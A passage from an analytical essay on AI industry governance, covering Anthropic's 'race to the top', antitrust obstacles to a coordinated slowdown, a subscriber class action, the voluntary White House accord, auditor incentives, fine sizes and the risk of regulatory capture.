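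Amodei also argues that companies can draw each other towards safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The spread of safety policies to 11 other companies fits his account. But Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to advance AI as well as a race on safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

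### An agreement that might be illegal

If the companies agreed to slow development, they could break US competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, but they weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a collective promise to slow development could be treated as the first kind of agreement. Courts would view a promise to do safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

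Some lawyers think a safety agreement could survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. Roger Alford, another former official there, points out that an agreement to withhold safety measures could itself be illegal. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

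AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use the rules to keep competitors out.

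The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered to meet with any leading AI company that had a concern, and the department has considered new guidance. New guidance could build on a 2014 statement that allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, that statement covers technical warnings but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their speed or release dates. Guidance also binds only the agency that issues it, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

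In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They claim that the companies have coordinated since July to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs agree that AI should slow down for safety's sake, but they want each company to answer for its own conduct. Altman has said that OpenAI can begin its safety work without an antitrust exemption.

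A social planner would weigh the subscribers' loss against the reduction in risk. Suppose an agreement costs 100 million subscribers $10 each, or $1 billion in total. If it reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by one in a million, it saves 340 lives on average, worth $3.4 billion at the $10 million a life that Jones uses. A court that looked only at the subscribers would prohibit this agreement even though it benefits society. But if the agreement did not reduce the risk, the subscribers would lose $1 billion without any benefit, and a court would find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

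Firms that watch and respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, need no contract, and competition law lets a company slow its own work. Embedded evaluators do not require an agreement between rivals either. Competition law is therefore the most serious obstacle where firms need to agree on a common threshold or settle doubts about each other's intentions. Felstead adds that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it.

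### Regulators with other aims

In most of the models, the regulator wants to maximise social welfare and can enforce its decisions. Responsibility in the United States is more divided. Competition officials protect competition, courts hear complaints from particular plaintiffs, and Congress and the president can disagree. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "HOAX". If he were right, the best policy even for a government that wanted to maximise social welfare would be hardly any restraint.

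Voters' goals may also differ from the planner's. Voters fear unemployment and cyberattacks as well as extinction, and a government could respond to the fear of unemployment by restricting AI in the workplace. That might do little about a company's internal development, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Even a government elected to control AI might therefore leave much of the catastrophic risk in place.

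So far, the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Companies could sign it as easily if they intended to race as if they intended to pace themselves. The first sign that the accord matters would be a company delaying a profitable release because its auditor objected.

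How strict an auditor is depends heavily on who chooses and pays it. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. An evaluator that depends on a developer for $200 million a year has a reason to be lenient, as did the garages whose customers wanted to pass. A long contract reduces this pressure only if the developer can't end it early.

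Some laws already bind AI companies. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The penalties partly determine whether such laws change companies' decisions as well as their documents. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

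Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at more than $65 billion. For a company of that size, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, and the largest Californian fine for one violation would be about eight minutes' revenue. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the European fine would be 0.2 percent of its value, far below the roughly 4 percent that deters a secret sprint in Fudenberg and Koh's example. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could deter it much more than the fine.

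### Who gains from common rules

Companies may ask for rules because rules keep competitors out. The American Conservative argues that strict regulation would burden new companies much more than rich, established ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Some smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

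Fixed costs are the main reason to take this seriously. If audits cost every developer $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $65 billion would spend 0.15 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend half. Amodei's principles would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing, but a new company would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor.

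A rule that benefits established firms may still benefit the public. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the total is the sum of the three columns before it.

| | Firms' profit | Benefit to consumers | Expected harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 5 | −6 | 3 |
| Speed limit for every firm | 6 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Barrier that keeps new firms out | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |

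The established firms gain equally from the speed limit and the barrier, so a regulator can't tell from their support which kind of rule it is. The regulator would have to check whether the rule slows the firms that requested it, whether prices rise, and whether a new company that meets the safety standard can still enter the market. Many real rules would both slow the established firms and keep out some new ones, and the regulator would then have to weigh the reduction in risk against the harm to consumers.

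Companies could also gain from a weak rule that replaces stricter ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that the industry might obtain a federal law that required some transparency and barred states from requiring more. They cited Washington State's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and was much weaker than the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak standard can also make a product less safe than no standard would.

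Brennan and colleagues had Amodei's earlier proposals in mind. His November plan would make federal law a minimum and let states set stricter rules in many areas. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. A firm that wanted only protection from competition and lawsuits would have little reason to propose either provision. But bills change in Congress, and a company can propose a strict law in an essay while its lobbyists work for a weaker one. If Anthropic is looking for protection, it will give up the speed limit and the liability provision during negotiations and fight hardest for limits on what states can do.
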